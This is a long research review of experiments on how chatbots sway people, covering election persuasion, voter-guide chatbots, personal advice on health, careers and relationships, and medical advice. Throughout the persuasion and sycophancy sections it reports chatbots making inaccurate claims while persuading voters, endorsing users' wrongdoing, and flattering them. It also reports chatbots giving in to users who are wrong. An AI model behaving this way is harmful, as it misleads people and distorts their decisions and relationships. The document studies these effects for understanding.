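David Rand, who consulted a chatbot about his school board election, was also a senior author of the best-known experiments on election persuasion. Before the 2024 presidential election, he and his colleagues asked 2,306 US citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Each person then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be positive, respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

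People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate shifted slightly further towards that candidate, and people who opposed the candidate shifted more in the same direction. The Harris chatbot changed the choice of one participant in 21 and the Trump chatbot one in 35, according to Futurism's *Based Voters*. One participant who had called Harris "fishy" beforehand wrote afterwards that she showed signs of being trustworthy.

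The team found similar effects before the 2025 elections in Canada, where the chatbots argued for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, where they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. The heise online article *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* reports that preferences in these experiments and a related British study moved by ten percentage points in some cases. About a third of the effect on voters remained more than a month later, according to an online summary of the team's paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

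In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite the instruction to be factual. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai link this to imbalances in what the models "know". The extra errors don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. In the US, the Trump chatbot was the less accurate of the two and changed fewer people's choices, though it may simply have been harder to persuade Trump's opponents to support him.

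### More claims, more persuasion

Rand's team found that facts and evidence, for example about policy, persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' personalities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) examined this more closely in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

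Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present facts and evidence. Presenting facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

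Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This figure comes from comparing the eight instructions, though, and an instruction that produces more claims may also change the tone and length of the answers. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.99.

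Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The most persuasive models became less accurate when told to rely on facts:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to present facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

When told to present facts, GPT-4o also made more checkable claims per conversation, more than 25 compared with fewer than ten otherwise. The number of errors therefore rose much more than the error rate. At the percentages above, a participant would read at least nine inaccurate claims instead of about two.

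"It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The experiments mostly support him. Telling one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of making so many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

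Long explanations had a similar effect in the Irvine experiments, where they made people more confident in an answer without helping them spot mistakes. Nobody can check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation, and people may take the number of claims as a sign that the chatbot knows its subject. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the tone while keeping the claims the same, so their results cannot separate the effect of sounding knowledgeable from that of the arguments. Some of the persuasion may also have been reasonable, since most of the claims were accurate and people ought to change their minds when they learn something relevant.

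A campaign would not need a leading model to do this. The researchers trained a program to predict which of at least 12 replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, roughly matching a much larger commercial model. They estimate that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

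Conversation seems to matter as well as content. In the accepted version of their *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation moved them by 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring added little in both studies. The British study by Hackenburg and colleagues is stronger evidence on conversation because it was much larger, but it compared long exchanges with a single short text, so people in conversation also read more.

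Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI might outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this by comparing AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and competitive debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive, but the contest was in writing, which suits AI because it can produce a page of arguments in seconds.

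### Warnings about the chatbot

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that telling people AI wrote a message does not make it less persuasive. Warning them of political bias, however, had an effect in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 people in the US to talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Those who first read a short message saying that the AI was biased against their political side changed their minds less than those who read a neutral message.

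Trust therefore affects political persuasion, but people seem to care more about whose side the chatbot is on than about whether it is a machine. Such a warning is also a poor guide to accuracy. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus view of academic economists and not to invent evidence, so people who resisted because of the warning were probably rejecting sound information, a case of underreliance. Politicians who accuse chatbots of bias could have the same effect on voters.

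### Chatbots meant to inform

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether chatbots misinform people who use them to research politics. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the main trial, in which 1,147 people researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Before and after their research, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about all four topics.

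The chatbot and search groups both came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by nearly the same amount. The chatbot group took about 18 minutes on average and the search group about 20. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found similar results in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no internet access and were confident in what they had learned, but Google searches had similar effects on learning and confidence.

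The institute also surveyed UK voters just after the 2024 general election. Among those who had used chatbots for political information, 87% considered them accurate and 62% politically neutral. The trial suggests that this trust was about as justified as trust in a web search. But it could not show whether the answers these voters had received were right, and its fixed list of statements would miss false claims about anything else. Models and search engines have changed since the trial. The chatbots it tested mostly worked without live web access, and search engines now add AI summaries.

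The trial did not measure votes. In the survey, 60% of these users said the chatbot had not influenced their voting intentions, and most of the others said it had encouraged them to vote. But people may not notice every influence. In the trial, researching a topic moved participants' opinions in a progressive direction, to the same extent with a chatbot as with a search engine, so looking for information can evidently change political views even when nobody is trying to change them.

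A follow-up with 1,711 people is weak evidence that people can resist a persuasive chatbot, although its result seems to contradict the research on persuasion. The researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a side chosen at random, and neither version had a different effect on factual beliefs than ordinary GPT-4o. But a chatbot that pushes half its users towards a true statement and half away from it could change many minds without changing the average belief.

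#### Voter guides with a chatbot attached

Several teams have built chatbots that answer from official or nonpartisan texts. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters either the state's official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures or a chatbot that answered from that guide. The measures concerned the minimum wage, rent control and penalties for theft and drug crimes. Participants then took a quiz, during which they could consult their assigned source.

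The chatbot made no difference on basic questions, whose answers appear near the start of the guide. On questions that required reading further, people with the chatbot scored 18% higher and answered 10% faster. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. In the experiments with film questions, a chatbot had made people less accurate and more confident. The results probably differ because this chatbot drew on the document that contained the answers, while the one in the film experiments made up details.

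This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot can improve voters' calibration, but the improvement didn't last. A week later, the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz taken without the guide or the chatbot. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or how they voted on the measures, although these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

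Another guide, based on data from the nonpartisan site Ballotpedia, seems to have influenced voters' choices more. Stanford Impact Labs reports that in a test with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, they were more likely to say they intended to vote and chose candidates closer to their own policy views. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that they also felt more positive about supporters of the opposing party.

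Users had good reason to trust answers based on Ballotpedia, but their ratings don't show whether the answers were accurate. Voters who need a guide to an obscure contest are unlikely to spot a wrong answer about it. The closer match between people's views and their candidates is encouraging, but it has two possible explanations. People may have found candidates who suited their views, or they may have adjusted their views to suit a candidate they already liked. The team plans to test a related assistant, VoteMate, against leading models for accuracy and neutrality.

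Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, led three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who supported no party. Participants talked with a chatbot that answered from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Macdonald (2026) reports that their knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on the issues they cared about and about four on others. This measured gain in knowledge is better evidence that the chatbot deserved trust than high user ratings would be.

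It had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. Sevi suggests that polarisation may have put young Americans off joining either side. Alternatively, the information may have confirmed what many of them already leaned towards. The team's earlier paper, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), likewise reports weaker effects on votes and on opinions of the parties than on knowledge.

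Telling people which party is closest to their views can change how they vote. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues studied ordinary voting advice applications during the 2024 UK election, using a panel survey and an experiment inside a real application. Using one shifted people's party preferences toward the advice and affected some of their votes. This suggests that a chatbot that names the best match would influence voters more than one that only explains the parties' positions, which makes the accuracy of the match more important.

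#### Trust without sources

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues, 2025), a German study of 331 people, tested a chatbot built on GPT-4o in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. Unlike the chatbots in the studies above, it had no official texts to draw on. The chatbot answered open questions, then asked for the user's views on up to ten statements and ranked the parties. Users typically rated their gain in understanding at 5 out of 7 and said they would use such a chatbot again.

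Users' trust in the chatbot was mixed. In ten follow-up interviews, many people said they hesitated to trust it because language models are generally unreliable and it did not disclose its sources. A 53-year-old man who had rated its accuracy at 7 out of 7 still said he would "never blindly rely on it" for elections. The odds that a user saw party bias in the answers rose by about a third with each step to the right on an 11-point political scale.

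It is hard to say how much of this trust the chatbot deserved, because users judged their own learning and nobody used another tool for comparison. Their caution about sources was sensible because the answers came from the model's training. The chatbot prompted people to think through their reasons but did not necessarily change their opinions. "It hasn't changed my opinion, but it has helped me categorize parties," one participant said. The participants leaned left and 88% had used the Wahl-O-Mat, so many had probably formed their views before they began.

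### From a survey answer to a vote

Persuasive chatbots probably have much smaller effects on real elections than in experiments. Most of these studies measured opinions or intentions on a scale, and someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will still vote for the opponent. Participants may also report more change than they feel, because they know what the researchers are testing. And a shift in opinion has no effect on the result if the person doesn't vote.

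Opinions also move partly back toward where they started. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. During a campaign, the effect might fade faster as voters hear the other side's arguments, especially if both sides use chatbots.

The biggest obstacle may be getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Participants were paid, and most continued past two exchanges even though they could have stopped there and kept their fee. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people with other demands on their attention would choose to have long, dense political discussions with AI.

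To estimate roughly how much these limits matter, suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to talk with its chatbot, one in 21 of them changes sides, and 40% of those changes last until polling day. About one voter in a thousand would then vote differently (0.05 × 0.048 × 0.4). If they all switch from the main opponent, the margin changes by about 0.2 percentage points, which would decide only a very close election. The 5% is invented, and the 40% comes from British opinions about policy rather than votes, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

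### An assistant used every day

People who use a chatbot every day already go to it for help, without any prompting from a campaign, and have no particular reason to expect persuasion. The voters in Rand's experiments, by contrast, knew that the chatbot would take a side. If suspicion of bias makes people harder to persuade, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found, an assistant that seems neutral could have more influence per claim than an open advocate.

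Small effects can also build up. If each conversation moves an opinion by *s* points in the same direction, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift is left when the next one takes place, the total levels off at

$$\text{long-run shift}=\frac{s}{1-r}$$

If a conversation moves someone by one point and 40% of the effect remains after a month, one such conversation a month would add up to about 1.7 points. With one a week, about 80% of the effect would remain by the next conversation, and the total would approach five points. An experiment with a single conversation would detect at most the initial one-point effect.

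This is likely to exaggerate the effect, because an argument is less persuasive when people have heard it before and an ordinary assistant has no instructions to favour one side. An ordinary assistant's errors may also favour different sides and cancel out, though they don't always. In the German test with real voters' opinions, Gemini recommended the AfD too often, and a lean like that would push many users the same way. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback taught people to discount a bad adviser, but political advice rarely comes with such feedback.

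Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models at most a person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and nine personal details such as age and party. Tailoring based on this information hardly helped. A daily assistant may have far more information about its user, such as a year of questions about rent, work and family, so these experiments are a poor test of what it could do.

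## Personal advice on health, careers and relationships

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues ran a trial at the UK AI Security Institute to test whether people act on a chatbot's advice about their personal lives. The 2,302 participants, broadly representative of UK adults, each chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their lives. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem of their own with GPT-4o, while a control group talked with it about a hobby or interest. The researchers told participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution.

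Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, so dropouts could have distorted the figure only slightly.

### What the 75% figure measures

In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice. They had not asked for help with a problem, but GPT-4o still made suggestions in about two of every five exchanges. Some of these people may have said yes to please the researchers, or misremembered. Others may really have followed a suggestion, since a suggestion to try a new board game is easier to follow than one to confront a manager.

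If the control group's answers mostly reflected politeness or bad memory, only the 16-point difference between the groups would be evidence that personal advice influenced anyone. If those answers were mostly true, the 75.6% could be about right. The trial can't show which is the case because nobody observed what participants did. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show how many people would have gone to bed earlier or updated their CV anyway.

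The figure counts people and doesn't show how much of the advice each of them followed. Suppose a chatbot makes five suggestions and the user has a 20% chance of acting on each. The chance of acting on at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even though the user won't act on most of them. People were in fact more likely to report following advice if the chatbot had made more suggestions per reply, but the length of its replies made no difference.

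73.0% of people followed advice about health, 70.5% about relationships and 64.8% about careers. Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. All three rates are lower than 75.6%, even though nearly everyone outside the control group discussed one of these topics, so the researchers must have calculated the topic rates differently. These rates are best compared only with one another.

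### Serious problems and high stakes

Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to rate the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. Career moves and major relationship decisions counted as highly consequential, and marriage or divorce as very highly consequential. People reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the rate did not change reliably as the stakes rose. They reported following advice most often for problems of medium severity and least often for the most severe problems, where the rate was still 62%.

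Luettgau and colleagues are concerned that people did not become more cautious when a mistake could do them more harm. But most participants brought fairly low-stakes issues, and the researchers left seven people who received very high-stakes advice out of their chart because they were too few for a reliable estimate. Following advice can also be the cautious choice, as when a chatbot tells someone with chest pains to see a doctor.

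The high rate at which participants followed the advice is weak evidence of overreliance. Very little of the advice seems to have been harmful, so the trial can't show whether people would have rejected harmful advice. The researchers had paid clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to rate sample answers for harm. Agreement among these professionals was only slight to fair, which suggests that good personal advice is hard to define. The researchers removed the disputed examples and used the rest to train a filter, which replaced harmful messages before participants saw them. When they later reviewed the messages it had caught, they judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message.

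Participants rated the advice right after the conversation. Their ratings of how concrete, safe and valuable it was did not predict whether they later reported following it, but how strongly they intended to follow it and how surprising they found it did. The link with intention is weak evidence, because someone who has declared an intention may later remember having carried it out. The link with surprise is more informative, because if people had used the chatbot only to confirm what they already planned, they should have followed surprising advice less often.

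Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice. The researchers varied how safe, specific and personal GPT-4o's advice was meant to be, but not how sure it sounded, so the trial can't show whether a confident tone made people more likely to follow it.

### Whether the advice helped

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, this difference had disappeared, and both groups felt roughly as they had at the start. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, particularly about negative topics. Both findings can be true, because chatting about a hobby is probably more cheerful than either discussing a problem with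 a chatbot or writing in a journal.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but so did people who followed suggestions about their hobbies, which means the advice itself may not explain the difference. In both groups, followers also rated the advice about one point higher than non-followers did, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. Or people who tend to answer positively may have done so both about following the advice and about feeling better.

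Harm to a few people may not show up in an average, so the researchers also looked at short tests for depression and anxiety. About 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse, but the rate was similar whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby.

### When the chatbot knows about the user

For half of the people who discussed a problem, GPT-4o had access to their demographic details, questionnaire results and answers about the topic. This personalisation raised the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about eight percentage points. The personalised chatbot did not make more suggestions, so its suggestions may have suited people's circumstances better. Personalisation also slightly improved well-being at the follow-up, but not beyond the level of people who had talked about hobbies.

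Tailoring arguments to the individual hardly helped in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and it even backfired in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). In that experiment, 407 people decided on a budget for flood defences in a fictional city. They read a recommendation from experts, made a decision, and then talked with a chatbot that argued against the experts. For some participants, the chatbot explained its points in terms of their job, studies or hobbies. For some, it added praise and emojis.

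Each of these changes alone made the chatbot less persuasive, and together they made it no more persuasive than the plain version. Neither change had a detectable effect on people's final decisions. Whichever version they used, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. There was no correct answer, so they were not necessarily wrong to change their minds, but the result shows that a chatbot can greatly influence people without knowing anything about them.

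The two studies used personal information differently. In the UK trial, it was about the problem itself, such as someone's health or work. In the flood experiment, it only supplied analogies, and knowing that someone is a chef does not help a chatbot judge a flood budget. Personal information may therefore increase reliance mainly when it makes the advice more practical. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could be larger for assistants that remember months of conversations, but they did not test such an assistant.

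### How often chatbots take the user's side

Someone who asks for advice about an argument usually describes only their own side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond by giving 11 models three sets of messages. They report that the models endorsed the user's conduct 49% more often than people did.

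One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Another set described potentially harmful actions, including forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The third set contained general requests for advice. People endorsed the asker's conduct 39% of the time, and the models did so considerably more often.

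The Reddit result is less clear evidence of sycophancy than it seems. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to choose one of two verdicts, so choosing at random would also have favoured the poster about half the time. Because every poster was supposedly at fault, a model that judged disputes badly but without favouritism would have looked sycophantic.

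The general requests are better evidence of favouritism, but the researchers counted only answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the person had done. For a typical model, that was 885 of 3,027 answers. In those answers, the models clearly tended to take the user's side. The researchers report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

In a letter to *Science*, which had published the paper, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned its comparison of AI with humans. Meng argued that online comments may not reflect how people behave in real social situations, where they often flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers replied that they chose strangers with no stake in the dispute because people often expect AI to be a neutral outsider. They found similar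 results with paid online workers, but agreed that close friends might respond differently. A friend who always takes one's side may be no more sycophantic than a chatbot, but most people know to allow for a friend's loyalty.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations in which users asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of them, careers for 26% and relationships for 12%. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%), which they did most often when discussing relationships. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier.

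Anthropic used these patterns to train later models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in relationship advice. That is encouraging, but the company was testing its own product and used another Claude model as the judge. Anthropic's 9% figure is also not comparable with the 51% for Reddit posts, because it covers ordinary conversations, and the user may have been right in many of them.

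### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised the poster. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

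Participants then rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table gives the difference between people who got the supportive reply and people who got the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
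| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because participants knew more about them than a reply could tell them. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but an apology to an imaginary person has no consequences for the participant.

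People also trusted the supportive chatbot more than the critical one. In the live conversations, they rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Yet they described both chatbots as objective equally often (Stanford University, 2026), perhaps partly because the supportive one seldom told users outright that they were right and used neutral, academic-sounding language instead.

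### Comparisons with a neutral chatbot

Both the supportive and the critical replies could have caused these differences. People may feel less sure of themselves, and think less of a chatbot, after it calls them unreasonable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say they left it out because people often took neutral replies as support.

Later studies compared supportive chatbots with neutral ones, with mixed results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 people were assigned to a supportive, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. People with the supportive chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with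 the neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a supportive chatbot did not blame the other person involved more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one.

These studies did not repeat the original measures exactly, so they don't refute the finding about making amends. But they suggest that part of the original difference arose because criticism made people doubt themselves. This is still a concern for someone with a real conflict, because a chatbot that never criticises them may replace a friend who would have.

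Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those with the supportive one felt better understood and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They were also somewhat less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. By the end of the study, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family.

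*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found less evidence that agreement wins people over. In the study, 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Two versions were instructed to be sycophantic, one was instructed to put accuracy above agreement, and one had no special instructions. People did not trust the sycophantic versions more than the ordinary one, or change their opinions more often after talking to them. But the ordinary version already tended to agree with users. On one set of test questions, it sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the accuracy version and 90% for the more sycophantic of the two sycophantic versions. With only about 50 people using each version, the study could have missed modest effects.

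### Trust without accuracy

Agreement can build trust because people who can't check an answer tend to judge an adviser by their own opinion. Suppose a woman answers a series of yes-or-no questions and is 80% sure of each answer, but is right only 60% of the time. A chatbot that always agrees with her is also right 60% of the time, but she will think it is right 80% of the time because that is how sure she is of the answers it repeats.

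Now suppose she consults an independent adviser who is right 80% of the time. They will agree on 56% of the questions (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). She will give the adviser an 80% chance of being right on those and a 20% chance on the rest, which averages out at about 54% (0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.2):

| Adviser | Actual accuracy | Accuracy as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that always agrees | 60% | 80% |
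| Independent adviser | 80% | 54% |

She trusts the worse adviser much more. Overconfidence widens the difference, but even if she were well calibrated, and so only 60% sure of her answers, she would put the chatbot at 60% and the independent adviser at 51%. The example assumes that she never learns the right answers, which is realistic for many arguments with a partner or a boss.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), participants regarded chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. Brief conversations with the agreeable chatbots also made participants more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. The researchers attribute this effect to the one-sided facts the chatbots presented, but participants enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them.

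One-sided facts can mislead even someone who reasons well. If a man suspects that his partner is losing interest and asks a chatbot to look for signs of it in their messages, it may find five cold ones among several hundred. He would be right to worry more if those five had been picked at random, but the chatbot picked them because they fitted his suspicion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) sets out this argument formally and tests it with 557 people trying to discover a hidden rule. People who saw examples chosen to fit their current guess became more confident but got no closer to the rule. Those who saw unbiased examples discovered it about five times as often.

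### Agreement and confident tone

A confident tone makes an answer seem better informed whatever the listener already believes, while agreement persuades only someone who already holds the opinion. If two people on opposite sides of an argument each described it to the same chatbot, its agreement could reassure them both, although they can't both be right. A chatbot that hedged whenever its model confidence was low would help users who take tone as a sign of knowledge. It would do less for someone who wants support, because "I can't be certain, but your reaction seems understandable" is both hedged and sycophantic.

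Warmth and flattery don't always increase trust. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the replies in a warmer style, the change didn't affect whether participants thought they were right or wanted to make amends. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people talk to a chatbot that either kept to its position or moved towards theirs, and was either complimentary or neutral. Moving towards the user's position raised trust if the chatbot was neutral but lowered it if it also paid compliments, presumably because the agreement then seemed insincere.

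*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit. Replies seemed warmer as they went from critical to affirming, but in most cases less warm once they became sycophantic. On personal relationships, however, the most flattering replies seemed warm again. In the UK trial, the chatbot's overall sycophancy did not predict whether people followed its advice. Flattery did, but only in an unplanned analysis, and people already inclined to follow the advice may have drawn more flattery from the chatbot.

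Subtle agreement is probably more dangerous than obvious flattery, which gives people a reason to be suspicious. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, supportive replies had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. None of these studies varied both how confident a chatbot sounded and whether it agreed, so it isn't known whether confident agreement is more persuasive than hesitant agreement.

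### Warning people about sycophancy

Telling people that a chatbot is sycophantic makes them trust it less, but may not do much to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being. Both warnings slightly lowered trust and made people less keen to use the chatbot again. Neither had a statistically significant effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

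The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The two warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11 standard deviations and lowered people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09. Both effects are small. The second could be due to chance, but it could also be real and nearly as large as the first.

Cheng and colleagues had found a similar gap between trust and influence. They told some participants that a person had written the replies and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no significant difference to how much the replies influenced them. Someone who says they don't trust a chatbot's view of their marriage may therefore still come away more convinced that their spouse is to blame.

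### What people choose

Many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with a supportive, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. 54.6% chose the supportive one when asked which they would most like to keep talking to, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said theirs was the most objective. Many people may therefore have wanted company more than a second opinion, which is reasonable as long as they don't mistake the chatbot's support for an independent opinion.

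In an experiment by Park and colleagues on everyday dilemmas, participants most often picked an adviser who shared their values but argued for the opposite conclusion. A chatbot might keep people's trust while disagreeing with them if it first showed that it understood what they cared about. The experiment did not measure whether people then took the advice.

Naveed and Fain found that people who discussed policies with GPT-5.4-mini rated a version instructed to be accurate as less trustworthy than the ordinary version. They also rated it as less respectful and less satisfying to talk to than any of the other three versions in the study. These people did not see the results of another test, which measured how well each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The accuracy version scored 81.9%, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one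 8.7%. A company that chose among the four based on user ratings would therefore have rejected the version that gave in least often to a user who was wrong.

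## Medical and financial advice, where results can be scored

Doctors can usually agree on the right answer to a medical test case, and anyone can calculate which of two funds costs more. So in these fields, researchers can compare how much people trust advice with how good it is, which is rarely possible for advice about a partner or a vote. Self-reports alone don't show whether the advice was good. Most people in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues said they had followed a chatbot's health advice, but the trial did not score whether that advice was medically correct.

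### Where medical advice gets lost

Chatbots do fairly well when researchers ask them medical questions directly. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* describes ChatGPT's accuracy in earlier research as moderate to high, both on general health questions and on diagnosing symptoms. However, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, reports that chatbots did not consistently give appropriate guidance in emergencies.

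In an Oxford-led trial, Bean and colleagues tested whether this ability helps the public. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read medical scenarios, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used any source they liked.

When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot.

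In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined, the participant's first message contained only part of the relevant information, so the chatbot had less information than when it was given the whole scenario. It still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of all conversations, but participants left about half of those mentions out of their final answers. Some may have rejected the right suggestion, which would be underreliance, while others may have overlooked it among several possibilities.

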